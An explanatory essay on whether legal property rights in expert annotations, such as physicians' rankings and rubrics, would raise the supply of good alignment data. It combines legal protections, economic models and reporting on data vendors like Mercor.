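# Would property rights in expert annotations increase the supply of high-quality alignment data?

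## What expert annotations are and how they can be protected

An expert annotation is a qualified person's judgment about a piece of content, recorded to train or test an AI model. For example, a doctor might note which of two answers to a patient is safer, or a lawyer might mark a draft contract. AI developers use these annotations as alignment data, which is data for training a model to follow human intentions and standards or for testing whether it does.

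Expert annotations are expensive to make and cost almost nothing to copy. They are also non-rival, meaning that one developer can train on a file without using it up for others. Outside Europe, the maker of a data set usually has no general right to stop strangers from copying its contents. A property right would change that, because it binds everyone, including people who signed no contract. It might increase the supply of good data, since copiers could no longer undercut the producer, but it might also keep other researchers and developers from using data they would have put to use.

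### One comparison, three kinds of record

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Answer A advises against it, because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, and suggests paracetamol. Answer B recommends ibuprofen with food and says to call a doctor if stools turn black. A physician ranks A above B, giving A 8 points out of 10 and B 2. She also writes down the criteria she used: 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for offering a safer painkiller, and 2 for naming a sign of bleeding that needs a doctor.

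Her ranking is a preference label. Developers use preference labels to train a reward model, a program that reads an answer and returns a single number for how good it is. The standard formula, which Lambert (2025) derives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, turns two such scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

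Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

Training penalises the reward model more heavily the lower the probability it gives to the physician's choice. Suppose the physician chose A, but the model initially scores B one point higher. It then gives A a probability of 27%, and the penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 1.31. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the penalty, which raises A's score relative to B's. Once A is one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31. After many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no physician has read, and a further stage of training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score well.

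A preference label records which of two responses an annotator preferred, but not why. The label would be the same whether the rejected response was dangerous or merely clumsy, so some projects collect more detail. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia gathered over 40,000 comparisons. Annotators rated each pair on a scale with six degrees of preference, or marked "neither response is valid", and were asked to justify their choice in a sentence or two.

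The physician's marks, 8 and 2, turn the two texts into graded answers, which a developer can convert into a preference label or use to train an automatic marker. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) describes training such a marker. On a demanding 19-point scheme for diagnostic reasoning, the base model agreed with physicians on 46% of responses. After it was trained on 93 physician-scored responses from just two cases, it agreed with them on 61%; physicians agreed with one another 67% of the time. A set of 93 graded answers fits in an email attachment, so even a small leak can carry a good deal of value.

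Her list of criteria is a rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a second model checks an answer against each criterion, adds up the points for the criteria the answer meets and divides by the total available. Answer A earns (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8 and answer B earns 2 / 10 = 0.2. This score is the reward the chatbot learns from. Other schemes subtract points for harmful content. For example, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses criteria with positive or negative values.

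*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding up points loses information, because quite different answers can get the same total. On the warfarin rubric, an answer that only warns about bleeding scores 0.5. An answer that suggests paracetamol and lists black stools but never mentions the danger also scores 0.5, though few physicians would call the two equally good.

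Even so, a rubric contains more information than a ranking. Scoring two answers against a rubric shows which criteria each one met and gives a preference between them, but the criteria can't be recovered from the preference alone. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument for collecting rubric verdicts. A rubric can also be used to mark any number of new answers to the same question.

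In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did something close to the warfarin example on a large scale. Three physicians judged each of 7,034 pairs of answers. A language model drafted a rubric from the majority's choice, and physicians corrected the draft until two of them accepted it. The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost about $15,000. Training on the corrected rubrics raised a small model's score from 5.2% to 22.9% on the hard portion of HealthBench, a test built from health conversations and physicians' rubrics. Training on the uncorrected drafts alone raised it to 21.2%, though those drafts already drew on the physicians' votes.

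The team then condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles and used them to generate new rubrics for the same questions, which did slightly better still on that test, at 24.4%. Somebody who obtained the principles could therefore get much of the benefit without copying any of the original rubrics, and a legal right that covers only the file might not extend to the principles.

### What counts as high quality

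Buyers want "high-quality" data, which means data with four properties that do not always occur together. A high-quality annotation is correct, and other qualified judges would agree with it. It also deals with a case hard enough to teach the model something, and it rewards behaviour that people want from the model.

The reason to pay experts for annotations is to get correct ones. When the physicians in the ClinAlign project relabelled comparisons that ordinary chatbot users had already judged, they agreed with the users only 60 to 64% of the time.

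Experts agree with each other less than an outsider might expect. The three ClinAlign physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from three coin tosses. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47. In the evaluation of *MedSonor* (2026), a medical model that works with clinical audio, pairs of physicians made the same choice 59.6% of the time, and all six agreed on only four of 18 shared comparisons. The ten physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) agreed more about whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of about 0.61. They barely agreed on how difficult the questions were (0.21 on a related measure), so a buyer who orders "hard cases" from a vendor may get cases that other experts don't consider hard.

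Some of this disagreement is error, but even more careful annotators would still disagree about decisions that depend on values. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians made 50 such clinical decisions, and pairs of physicians made the same choice in 38% to 82% of cases.

Discarding difficult material can also raise agreement figures. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference. They used a version of the measure that treats small differences leniently, kept the three most similar judgments on each comparison, and dropped the comparison if even those three were far apart. Strict recruitment and checking also helped. But according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), disagreement tends to be concentrated in complex or ambiguous requests. These are often the requests on which a model most needs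 guidance. A data vendor (a company that recruits annotators, checks their work and sells the result to AI developers) could therefore improve its consistency figures by selling easier data.

Correct and consistent marks can still reward the wrong thing. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens, roughly 40 words, of each of four diagnostic cases, and it earned at least 80% of the available marks on every one. They suspect that the rubrics reward good guesses as well as sound reasoning. Human judges also tend to favor flattery and long answers, and Lambert warns that models pick up such biases from preference data.

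A buyer can write a quality standard into a contract and refuse to pay for bad labels, but property rights can cover bad labels too. Europe's database right, for instance, depends on investment, so a large, costly file of careless judgments could qualify. Protecting more data would not necessarily increase the supply of good data.

### Contract, secrecy, copyright and the database right

The holder of a file of expert annotations has four legal ways to stop someone from copying it. The periods of protection given below are the usual ones, but details differ between countries.

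| Protection | Whom it binds | What triggers it | How long it lasts | After a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Those who agreed to it | An agreement | As long as the parties agreed | A claim against whoever broke the agreement, but normally none against a stranger |
| Secrecy (trade secret law) | People who take the secret improperly, or who receive it and know or should know that somebody did | Value that comes from secrecy, and reasonable steps to keep it | Until the information becomes public | A claim against the taker and knowing recipients; once the secret is generally known, protection ends |
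| Copyright | Everyone | Original human expression | Usually the author's life plus 70 years | A claim against anyone who copies the protected expression, subject to exceptions |
| Database right (EU and UK) | Everyone within its territory | Substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents | 15 years, with a new term after substantial new investment | A claim against anyone who takes or reuses a substantial part |

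ACC Docket's *IP Challenges in the Data-fueled AI World*, an article for company lawyers, mainly distinguishes contracts, which bind only the parties, from intellectual property, which its owner can enforce against anyone. Trade secret protection falls between the two, because it can apply to people who signed nothing, but only if they acted improperly or had reason to know that someone else did. It is doubtful that a single label is original enough for copyright.

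In 2026 attackers got into Mercor, a data vendor, through a tampered version of a common open-source library. The theft may have exposed how leading laboratories train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), and Meta suspended its work with the company. If a file of graded answers from such a breach appeared on a public website, and a small developer with no link to the vendor or its customers downloaded it, the vendor would have no contract to enforce against that developer. A trade secret claim would require the vendor to show that the developer knew, or should have known, where the file came from, and if enough people had downloaded the file, it might no longer be secret. Under copyright or a database right, the vendor would need to show that the developer copied protected material. Not knowing the file's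 source might reduce the damages the developer owed, but it would not ordinarily make the copying lawful.

Proving what a recipient knew can be hard. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a trade secret suit by the AI company xAI against its rival OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). A vendor that can name the person who took its files has a more direct target. Scale AI, another data vendor, sued Mercor and a former Scale executive in 2025, alleging that he had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, his new employer (Axios, *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*). Lawyers told Law360 that such suits are popular partly because AI technology has little other protection (*In AI Race,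 Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*).

A property right against copying would not stop a competitor from hiring other physicians and asking them the same questions. It also would not help an owner who never finds out about the copying, and an owner can seldom tell from a finished model which files were used to train it.

### Who would hold a new right, and how to judge it

A legislature that created such a right would have to assign it to the annotator who made the judgment, the data vendor that organised the work, or the AI developer that paid for it.

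Giving the property right to annotators could become unmanageable, even though it sounds fair. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3-Preference, and a user who needed permission from each of them would give up. More likely, vendors would make annotators sign away the right before they started work. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) found that only seven of 24 major data deals paid the original creators, which suggests that an individual annotator would have little bargaining power.

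For a vendor, the right would matter most for speculative data, which it produces at its own risk and then sells to any willing buyer. Commissioned data is usually paid for by a developer, who benefits from training on it even if others later get a copy. Giving the developer the right might therefore do little to encourage production of the data, while still letting the developer stop others from using it.

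Two questions apply to every form of protection, wherever it comes from and whoever holds it:

1. Did protection lead anyone to make data that would not otherwise exist?
2. Did it keep anyone from using data that would have been useful?

A large protected collection does not show that the legal right led to its creation, because a customer or a public funder might have paid for it anyway. Testing that requires comparing the same kind of data before and after a change in the law, or in places with and without the right. Evidence on whether the right prevents research is harder to find, since researchers who drop a project for lack of a licence rarely publish anything about it.

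## When a right against copying leads to more data: the economic argument

The argument that a property right would increase the supply of expert annotations has five premises:

1. Annotations are costly to make and cheap to copy.
2. Copying lowers what producers earn.
3. Producers who expect to earn less make less.
4. A right to stop copying restores their earnings.
5. The extra data are good, and developers use them for alignment.

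European lawmakers relied on much the same reasoning when they created the database right. They wrote in the 1996 directive that others could copy a database for a fraction of what it costs to design one independently. Bitton (2005), in *A New Outlook on the Economic Dimension of the Database Protection Debate*, found little dispute among legal scholars about the reasoning in general. One of them, Jerome Reichman, explained that databases are especially exposed to copying because what makes them valuable is openly visible. A copier can use it at once, which leaves the producer no head start to earn back the investment. Each firm then does better by waiting for another to pay for the data.

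Bitton doubts that the argument applies to databases as widely as its supporters think. Much of what producers sell is the value they add to raw records, and contracts, trade secret law, technical locks and computer crime laws already protect them. For similar reasons, a data vendor that delivers new judgments every month loses little when somebody copies last year's file. Copying lowers earnings only if the copier would otherwise have paid, so a vendor loses nothing when a hobbyist who would never have bought the file downloads a leaked copy.

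### A data set that costs $3 million

Suppose a vendor could produce a set of graded medical answers for $3m, and five AI labs would each gain $1m from using it. If the vendor can prevent copying, it sells the set to all five at $0.8m each. It takes in $4m and makes a $1m profit, and each lab comes out $0.2m ahead.

Now suppose three of the labs can get a free copy. The other two pay $1.6m between them, which leaves the vendor $1.4m short. Raising the price doesn't help, because even at the full $1m each, the two would bring in only $2m. A vendor that expects this won't make the data set, so all five labs go without data that is worth $5m to them and would have cost $3m to make.

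| Labs that copy | Labs that pay $0.8m | Vendor's revenue | Does the vendor make the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $4.0m | Yes |
| One | 4 | $3.2m | Yes |
| Two | 3 | $2.4m | No |
| Three | 2 | $1.6m | No |

With one copier, the vendor loses most of its profit but still makes the data set. With two, it could just break even by charging the other three the full $1m. So a right against copying can reduce copying and increase profits without increasing supply.

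The labs could also solve the problem themselves by paying in advance. If each put in $0.6m, they would cover the cost and each would gain $0.4m. But any one lab does better by staying out and copying, since the other four could still fund the work at $0.75m each. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a contract signed before production would work much like a property right, if the parties could find each other and agree. This might be possible with five labs but probably not with fifty.

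The result changes if one of the labs values the data at $4m. That lab can commission the whole set for, say, $3.3m, so the vendor has a paying customer before any physician starts work. The right then does not increase supply, and it could do harm. If the other four labs would still gain $1m each from a copy, the first lab would waste $4m of value by using the right to exclude them.

There is an exception if part of that $4m comes from having data that competitors lack. If the data would be worth only $2m to the lab once competitors had copies, the lab won't commission the set unless it can keep the file to itself. Secrecy may be enough, and a right would be a useful backup in case the file leaked.

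A right against copying therefore matters most for data of moderate value to many buyers, where no single buyer would pay the whole cost but several together would. Some safety data fit this description. For example, every company whose chatbot answers health questions could use physicians' judgments about dangerous drug interactions, but few would win many customers with them. A lab has more reason to commission data that make its model noticeably better at law or programming, because it can charge for the improvement.

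But the argument can also fail because safety data have low commercial value. Much of the benefit goes to patients and the public, who aren't the vendor's customers. If the five labs would pay only $0.4m each, the vendor can collect at most $2m. Even a perfectly enforced right would leave it $1m short of its costs, however much harm the data would prevent. Data like these need someone to pay on the public's behalf, or a regulator to give the labs a reason to pay more.

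### The university that can't pay

If the original example also included a university, its researchers might want to use the graded answers to check how safe the labs' chatbots are. With a budget of $20,000, they couldn't afford the $0.8m price and would go without, even though another copy would cost the vendor almost nothing.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes a general conflict between encouraging people to produce information and letting others use it. Once information exists, everyone who can benefit from it should have it for no more than the cost of sending it, but at that price nobody has a financial reason to produce it. Property rights give people that reason by letting them charge more, but the better they do this, the more they restrict use.

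The vendor could offer the university a $20,000 licence and be slightly better off. It may still refuse because the labs might demand the same discount, because drafting the licence would cost more than it brings in, or because a student might post the file online. The property right that supports the $0.8m price could also make a cheap academic licence safer to offer, since the vendor could pursue anyone who used a leaked copy.

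High prices have kept researchers from useful data before. After the United States moved to privatise its Landsat satellites, the price of an image rose from about $400 to about $4,400. Bitton recounts that some commercial and government customers could afford this, but most academics couldn't. Two economists, both paid consultants for the information industry, blamed how officials had written the privatisation contract. Their explanation suggests that an owner's terms matter as well as ownership.

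### Buying data without seeing it

Even if a right brings in more money, the money has to go to good data. Arrow identified a paradox that makes this difficult. A buyer can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and once they have it they no longer need to pay. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think the problem is especially bad for data, because someone who inspects a file can leave with a perfect copy, while someone who inspects a machine only learns something about it.

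Arrow suggested that a buyer who can't inspect information before buying it may judge its value by the average value of similar information bought in the past. Suppose a file of carefully graded answers costs $3m to make and is worth $1m to each of five labs, while a carelessly graded file costs $0.5m and is worth $0.2m to each. If the labs expect half the files on sale to be careless, each will pay at most the average value, $0.6m. Five sales at that price bring in $3m, so the careful vendor breaks even and the careless one makes $2.5m. This gives vendors an incentive to be careless, and as more of them are, the average value falls and the careful vendor loses money.

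If the labs could inspect the files properly, the careful vendor could charge $0.8m again and make $1m. The careless vendor could charge no more than $0.2m and would make at most $0.5m, so vendors would make more by being careful.

A property right might make such inspection easier. The vendor could give the lab the complete file to train a small model on, and the lab would then have to buy the file or delete it. A trial agreement can already do some of this, but a property right would also give the vendor a claim against outsiders if the trial copy leaks, which should make vendors more willing to allow trials.

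That works only if the vendor can catch a lab that keeps using a file it didn't buy. A lab could also learn a good deal just by reading the file, and then write general principles like those ClinAlign drew from its rubrics. Arrow expected legal protection for information to be only partial for this kind of reason, since it is hard to define one item of information sharply enough to distinguish it from similar ones.

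A right based on investment, like Europe's, depends on how much a vendor spent on its data rather than how accurate the data is, but a vendor earns nothing from the right alone. A careless vendor still has to find customers, and labs that can inspect its file will offer very little for it. Quality improves if the right leads to better inspection, but probably doesn't if labs keep buying data without inspecting it.

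Commissioning also avoids the paradox, because the lab specifies the work, checks samples as they come in and can stop paying if they are poor. The lab also takes on the vendor's risk. Arrow discussed a similar arrangement in military procurement, the cost-plus contract, under which the government covers a supplier's costs and adds a fee. This lets the government choose suppliers for their efficiency rather than their ability to absorb a loss, but it also weakens suppliers' incentive to keep costs down.

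A property right leaves the producer with the risk that no lab will want the data. If a data set costs $3m to make and has only a 50% chance of earning $4m, its expected revenue is $2m, so the vendor won't make it on speculation even if nobody can copy it.

### Whether sellers can get a good price

The fourth premise, that a right restores earnings, assumes that the vendor can get $0.8m from each lab. But the labs could wait until the vendor has spent its $3m and finished the data set, then offer $0.4m each. The right lets the vendor refuse, but it would then earn nothing, so it accepts the $2m total. A vendor that expects this won't start the data set.

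Dai and colleagues studied how far a powerful buyer can push prices down. In their model, a single AI company sets a price for each creator, and each creator then decides how much effort to put in. Each further unit of effort is harder for a creator than the last. If the company can take the work without paying, the creators put in no effort at all. That supports the case for rights, but in the model rights don't raise effort to the best level.

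Suppose a creator's work overlaps with nobody else's, each unit of effort is worth $1 to the company, and effort h costs the creator h²/2 dollars. The combined gain to the creator and the company is highest at h = 1, where a little more effort would cost as much as it is worth. A creator offered a price of p dollars per unit supplies p units, so the company receives work worth p dollars, pays p² for it, and makes a profit of p(1 − p). That profit is highest at a price of 50 cents, so the company offers 50 cents and gets half the ideal effort. Even though the creator owns the work and sells it voluntarily, a quarter of the possible combined gain is lost.

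Effort falls less far below the ideal when creators produce similar work. Dai and colleagues found that in a large market of similar creators, effort settles at about 79% of the ideal. Because the creators' work is partly redundant, even an ideal planner would ask for little effort from each of them, and the company saves little by reducing it further. Dai and colleagues call the larger shortfall for original creators an "originality penalty". The penalty is relative to the ideal and doesn't mean that original creators get a lower price per unit than conventional ones.

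For annotations, the original creator might be a specialist in a rare disease, and the conventional creators might be general practitioners who mostly agree about common complaints. The specialist, whose judgments would be the hardest to replace, would hold back the most effort. Several labs bidding for the same specialist would have to offer more than a single lab would, so the 50% figure is best read as an extreme case.

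The model also depends on the company being able to measure the quality of the data it pays for. Dai and colleagues justify this by noting that companies use credentials, software tests and rubric scores as signs of quality. When those signs are unreliable, the problem of careless annotation returns.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models how redundancy can also lower prices. In its example, a platform buys personal data from two users whose characteristics are almost perfectly correlated. The first user's data are worth $1 to the platform (taking dollars as the unit), and that user values keeping them private at only 50 cents, so the first user sells. The platform can then guess nearly everything about the second user, who has little privacy left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. The second user's data reveal just as much about the first, so the first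 user's price also falls to almost nothing.

If the second user values privacy at more than the $1 the platform gains, the first user's sale can be a bad outcome because it reveals information the second user didn't want to share. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that such markets can produce too much data sharing. They propose an intermediary that would remove from each user's data whatever reveals information about other people.

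That conclusion does not apply to expert annotations, because the harm comes from lost privacy, and a cardiologist who ranks two chatbot answers reveals very little about other cardiologists' private lives. The model also leaves out the cost of making data, because the users' data already exist. The effect on price does carry over. If two cardiologists would rank nearly every pair of answers the same way, a lab that has one set of rankings will pay little for the other, and no property right will change that. Vendors who see low prices may blame copying when the cause is that their data resemble what buyers already own.

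### Owners who would rather not sell

Data are non-rival, so the largest gains come when many organisations use the same file. Jones and Tonetti (2019) asked how ownership affects these gains in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. One of their examples is software that diagnoses skin cancer from labelled images. If each hospital network keeps its images to itself, every network trains a worse program than it could have with everyone's images.

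In their model, consumption produces data as a by-product, much as driving a car produces data about driving. Firms learn from their own data and from any they buy. A firm that sells data earns money but raises its risk of being replaced by a competitor. Consumers who own data don't face that risk, though they give up some privacy when they sell.

Jones and Tonetti put plausible numbers into the model and compared four arrangements:

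| Arrangement | Share of data other firms use | Welfare compared with the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | More than 99% |
| Firms own the data | 13% | 93% |
| The law bans sales | 0% | 40% |

They present these figures as an illustration rather than a measurement of the economy. The 13% depends heavily on how much sharing data raises a firm's risk of being replaced by a new competitor. In the baseline, selling all of its data adds 20 percentage points to the yearly rate at which a firm is replaced. When they made this increase much smaller, firms shared more, and for some settings firm ownership did very slightly better than consumer ownership.

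Since data are a by-product of consumption in this model, it can't show whether a right would lead anyone to produce more. It does bear on who should hold the right. A lab that owns expert annotations is in the same position as Jones and Tonetti's firms, because a competitor could use them to catch up. An independent vendor has no chatbot to protect and earns more with every sale, so it is more likely to let others use the data, unless a lab pays it extra for exclusivity. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that most of the data licences they examined were non-exclusive, and that exclusive ones cost more.

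### Several owners, each with a veto

We have assumed so far that each data set has one owner. But a university that wants to study medical chatbots might need patients' questions, the chatbots' answers, the marks physicians gave those answers and the rubric that explains the marks. If a different company owns each of these, the university needs four licences, and a refusal by any one company ends the project.

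*The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (Heller, 1998) examined this problem after the end of Soviet rule. In Moscow, storefronts stood empty because too many parties could each block their use. An "anticommons" is the reverse of a common pasture, which is overgrazed because too many people have a right to use it and nobody can keep the others out.

Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, worked out the mathematics with a village parking lot. One person sells green permits, another sells red permits, and a driver needs both. The same calculation works for the university's four licences. Suppose licences cost nothing to issue and demand is

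Q = 1 − P

where P is the total price of all the licences a user needs and Q is the share of potential users who buy them. At a price of zero, everyone uses the data.

Each of k owners picks its own price p to maximise p × Q, taking the other owners' prices as given. If an owner raises its price slightly, it gains that amount from each remaining user, Q in all, and loses p on each user it drives away. It stops raising the price when the two are equal, at p = Q. All k owners reason this way, so the total price is kQ. Putting that into the demand equation gives Q = 1 − kQ, and therefore

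Q = 1 / (k + 1)

| Separate owners | Price each charges | Total price | Share of users served | Owners' combined revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.16 |

This also reduces the owners' earnings. Four owners together earn 0.16, while a single owner of everything would earn 0.25. When one of the four raises its price, it ignores the sales that the other three lose.

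The formula applies when users need every piece. A developer could drop the labels of any one of the 6,400 or so annotators who worked on HelpSteer3-Preference and hardly notice, so putting that number into the formula would give the wrong result that almost nobody could use the data. Where two vendors sell interchangeable rankings, having more owners lowers prices through competition. Bitton makes a related distinction between databases with only one possible source and those with close substitutes, such as the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw. The risk of an anticommons is greatest for pieces that nobody can easily replace, such as the specific questions that an entire field uses to test its models.

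Vendors also need licences to use other people's data. Suppose the producer of the $3m data set has to license existing questions and model answers, at $0.6m for each, before its physicians can start. Its costs rise to $4.2m, more than the $4m it can earn, so it abandons the project. A right that protects everyone's data can therefore reduce the amount of new data. Bitton considers this a particular danger for databases, since their producers rely on earlier material more than most authors do. She suspects it is also why the database industry split over new legislation, with companies that mostly produce data in favour and companies that mostly borrow it against.

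### Selling licences together

The usual reply to the anticommons problem is that owners can pool their rights and sell one licence. If the four owners in the example set a joint price of 0.50, half the potential users would buy, and each owner would earn about 0.063 instead of 0.04.

Buchanan and Yoon agree that joint action would restore the efficient result, but they assume that the owners don't trust each other enough to arrange it. For their parking lot, the efficient result is the one a single owner would choose, since a lot that is free to everyone fills up and becomes useless. Data don't get crowded, so giving them to another user costs nothing. A pool would raise use from 20% to 50%, but half of the users would still go without.

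How easily owners can form a pool depends on who they are. According to *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, an essay in The Wealth of the Commons, close-knit groups can sometimes organise themselves, and governments should help markets put scattered rights back together. Heller warned that this can be "brutal and slow", and thought that before handing out rights, lawmakers should consider what each owner would be entitled to block. For annotations, the simplest precaution would be to give one party the right over the questions, answers and marks in a data set.

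A pool can also be a way to fix prices. When the pooled files are complements, as the questions and the marks are, a joint price is lower than the sum of the separate prices. But if the files are substitutes, a joint price removes the competition that kept their prices low. Competition authorities would have to distinguish between the two cases.

Organisations such as ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters, mainly save everyone from negotiating thousands of separate deals. Dai and colleagues want a collective seller to counter the AI company's bargaining power, so theirs would also negotiate the price. It would pay creators in two parts.

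In the earlier example, the company offered 50 cents per unit and got half the ideal effort. At $1 per unit, the creator would supply the ideal amount, but the company would pay $1 for work worth $1 and gain nothing by taking part. The intermediary therefore keeps the $1 rate, so the creator still has a reason to put in more effort, and adjusts the total payment by a fixed sum. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the intermediary costs nothing to run, it deducts 25 cents. The creator then receives 75 cents for effort that cost 50 cents, and the company pays 75 cents for work worth $1. Each gains 25 cents, and together they gain the full 50 cents by which the work's value exceeds its cost.

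This assumes that the intermediary knows everyone's costs and how much each contribution is worth. Dai and colleagues accept that it wouldn't. They add that the intermediary would probably need an exemption from antitrust law, and that creators might have to be compelled to join. Someone would also have to set the price. For novels or news articles, the price readers already pay could serve as a guide. Expert annotations have hardly any use outside AI, so their prices would have to come from the negotiations that the intermediary is meant to fix.

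### The conditions for a larger supply

A right against copying increases supply when a vendor would expect to lose money on a data set without it and make money with it. For that to happen:

- Buyers together must value the data at more than it costs to make, while no single buyer values it enough to commission it alone. Cheap substitutes, such as labels written by AI models, lower what buyers will pay.
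- Copying must take away enough paying customers to sink the project, and contracts and secrecy must fail to prevent it. In the $3m example, the vendor could survive one copier at its usual price but not two.
- The vendor must be able to detect copying and prove it often enough that labs would rather pay.
- The vendor must be able to hold out for a price that covers its costs after it has already spent the money.
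- Any licences the vendor needs for its own inputs must cost less than the profit that the right makes possible, which was $1m in the example.

For the extra data to be good as well, buyers must be able to tell careful work from careless work before they pay.

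## How AI companies buy expert judgments today

AI labs usually commission expert annotations from a data vendor. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, the price is typically an hourly rate for the experts plus a charge for organising and checking their work. Since the lab agrees to cover the cost before the data exist, a right against copying should matter less for commissioned data than for data produced before there is a buyer.

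Mercor, the vendor hacked in 2026, is the best documented case. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to match engineers abroad with technology companies, using AI-conducted interviews. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals who could produce training data.

### From a lab's order to the finished file

Labs often order data on something their model does badly. Some want only tasks that the current model fails, so vendors pay people to write "stumpers", questions the model gets wrong. Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from people who do it. More than 30 of them describe it in an article by 科技迷M (2026), *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them").

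One of them, a former content marketer who uses the name Katya, had lost her work to ChatGPT. A recruiter's advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up led her to Mercor, where an AI called Melvin interviewed her about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job, on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

Several hundred people were already working on the project. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer and a detailed rubric for each. Each task took several hours. Managers called the lab only "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the data were for.

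Lawyers do similar work on contracts. Mercor's *Contract Lawyer* advertisement asks for complete "redlines" (the changes a senior lawyer would mark on a draft) and criteria for judging an AI's review of the same draft. Other projects are much larger. In one, a team of professionals spent days acting as the staff of an invented mining company considering a move into data centres, and produced the slides, meeting notes and forecasts such a company would have. A second team used those files to set tasks that a model would fail, and wrote rubrics and ideal answers for those tasks.

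Other workers then review the output, and some only grade rubrics that someone else wrote. The vendor delivers the result to the lab.

| Step | Who pays | Who loses if the lab cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The lab, in its own staff's time | The lab, if it has to start again |
| Recruitment | Mercor pays for interviews and checks; applicants give their time | Mercor and the applicants |
| Writing and grading | The lab, through Mercor's bill | Workers, who lose the remaining hours |
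| Review | The lab, through Mercor's bill | Reviewers, and the lab if it keeps unchecked work |
| Delivery | The lab | Mercor, which loses its margin on the unfinished part |

The project stopped two days after Katya started, and a few days later a manager announced that it was over. Katya had been saving for the deposit on an apartment. Mercor does warn lawyers in its advertisement that projects can be "extended, shortened, or concluded early depending on needs and performance".

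Suppose a lab orders 2,000 contracts marked by lawyers. Each takes five hours, including review, and the lawyers earn $100 an hour, so their pay totals $1m. If the vendor pays them two-thirds of what it charges, the lab's bill is $1.5m. If the lab cancels halfway and owes nothing for the rest, the lawyers lose $500,000 of expected pay and the vendor loses $250,000 of margin. The actual split of losses depends on what labs owe vendors for cancelling, and vendors don't publish those terms.

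Mercor's competitors work in much the same way but recruit differently. Surge AI advertises people with elite careers, such as litigators who have argued before the US Supreme Court and former project leaders at the consultancy McKinsey. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Handshake already ran a job site for students and recent graduates, and last year it began steering its users towards AI training work. It had a ready pool of job seekers, because in August 2025 employers were posting 16% fewer jobs on its site than a year earlier, while applications per job had risen 26%.

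### What Mercor earns and what it pays

Mercor took in $614m in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025, according to financial documents seen by the technology news site The Information (*Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). About 91% of the $614m came from companies that develop AI models. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

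The $614m is gross revenue, so it includes the money Mercor pays its contractors. About two-thirds of it goes to them, according to 茄子's (2026) summary of the same reporting, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after contractor pay and other direct costs, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects it to reach 46% next year and 56% by 2030.

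Gross margin isn't profit, since Mercor still has to pay for its own staff and software. But if customers could push Mercor's prices down to the cost of labour, its margin would not be widening, and it would not be forecasting that the margin will nearly double. The previous section's worry that a few powerful buyers would leave the seller with nothing doesn't apply to Mercor so far. It may apply better to the contractors, since a higher margin for Mercor usually means they get a smaller share of what customers pay.

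Mercor pays its contractors more than $4m a day, according to a New York Times story carried in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). About 30,000 people work through it in a typical week, so the average is around $930 a week each. That average hides a very wide range of hourly rates:

| Profession | Advertised hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
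| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
| Patent specialist | $85–120 | Mercor listing, 2026 |
| Geophysicist | $80–90 | Mercor listing, December 2026 |
| Copywriter | From $45 | Recruiter's advertisement to Katya |

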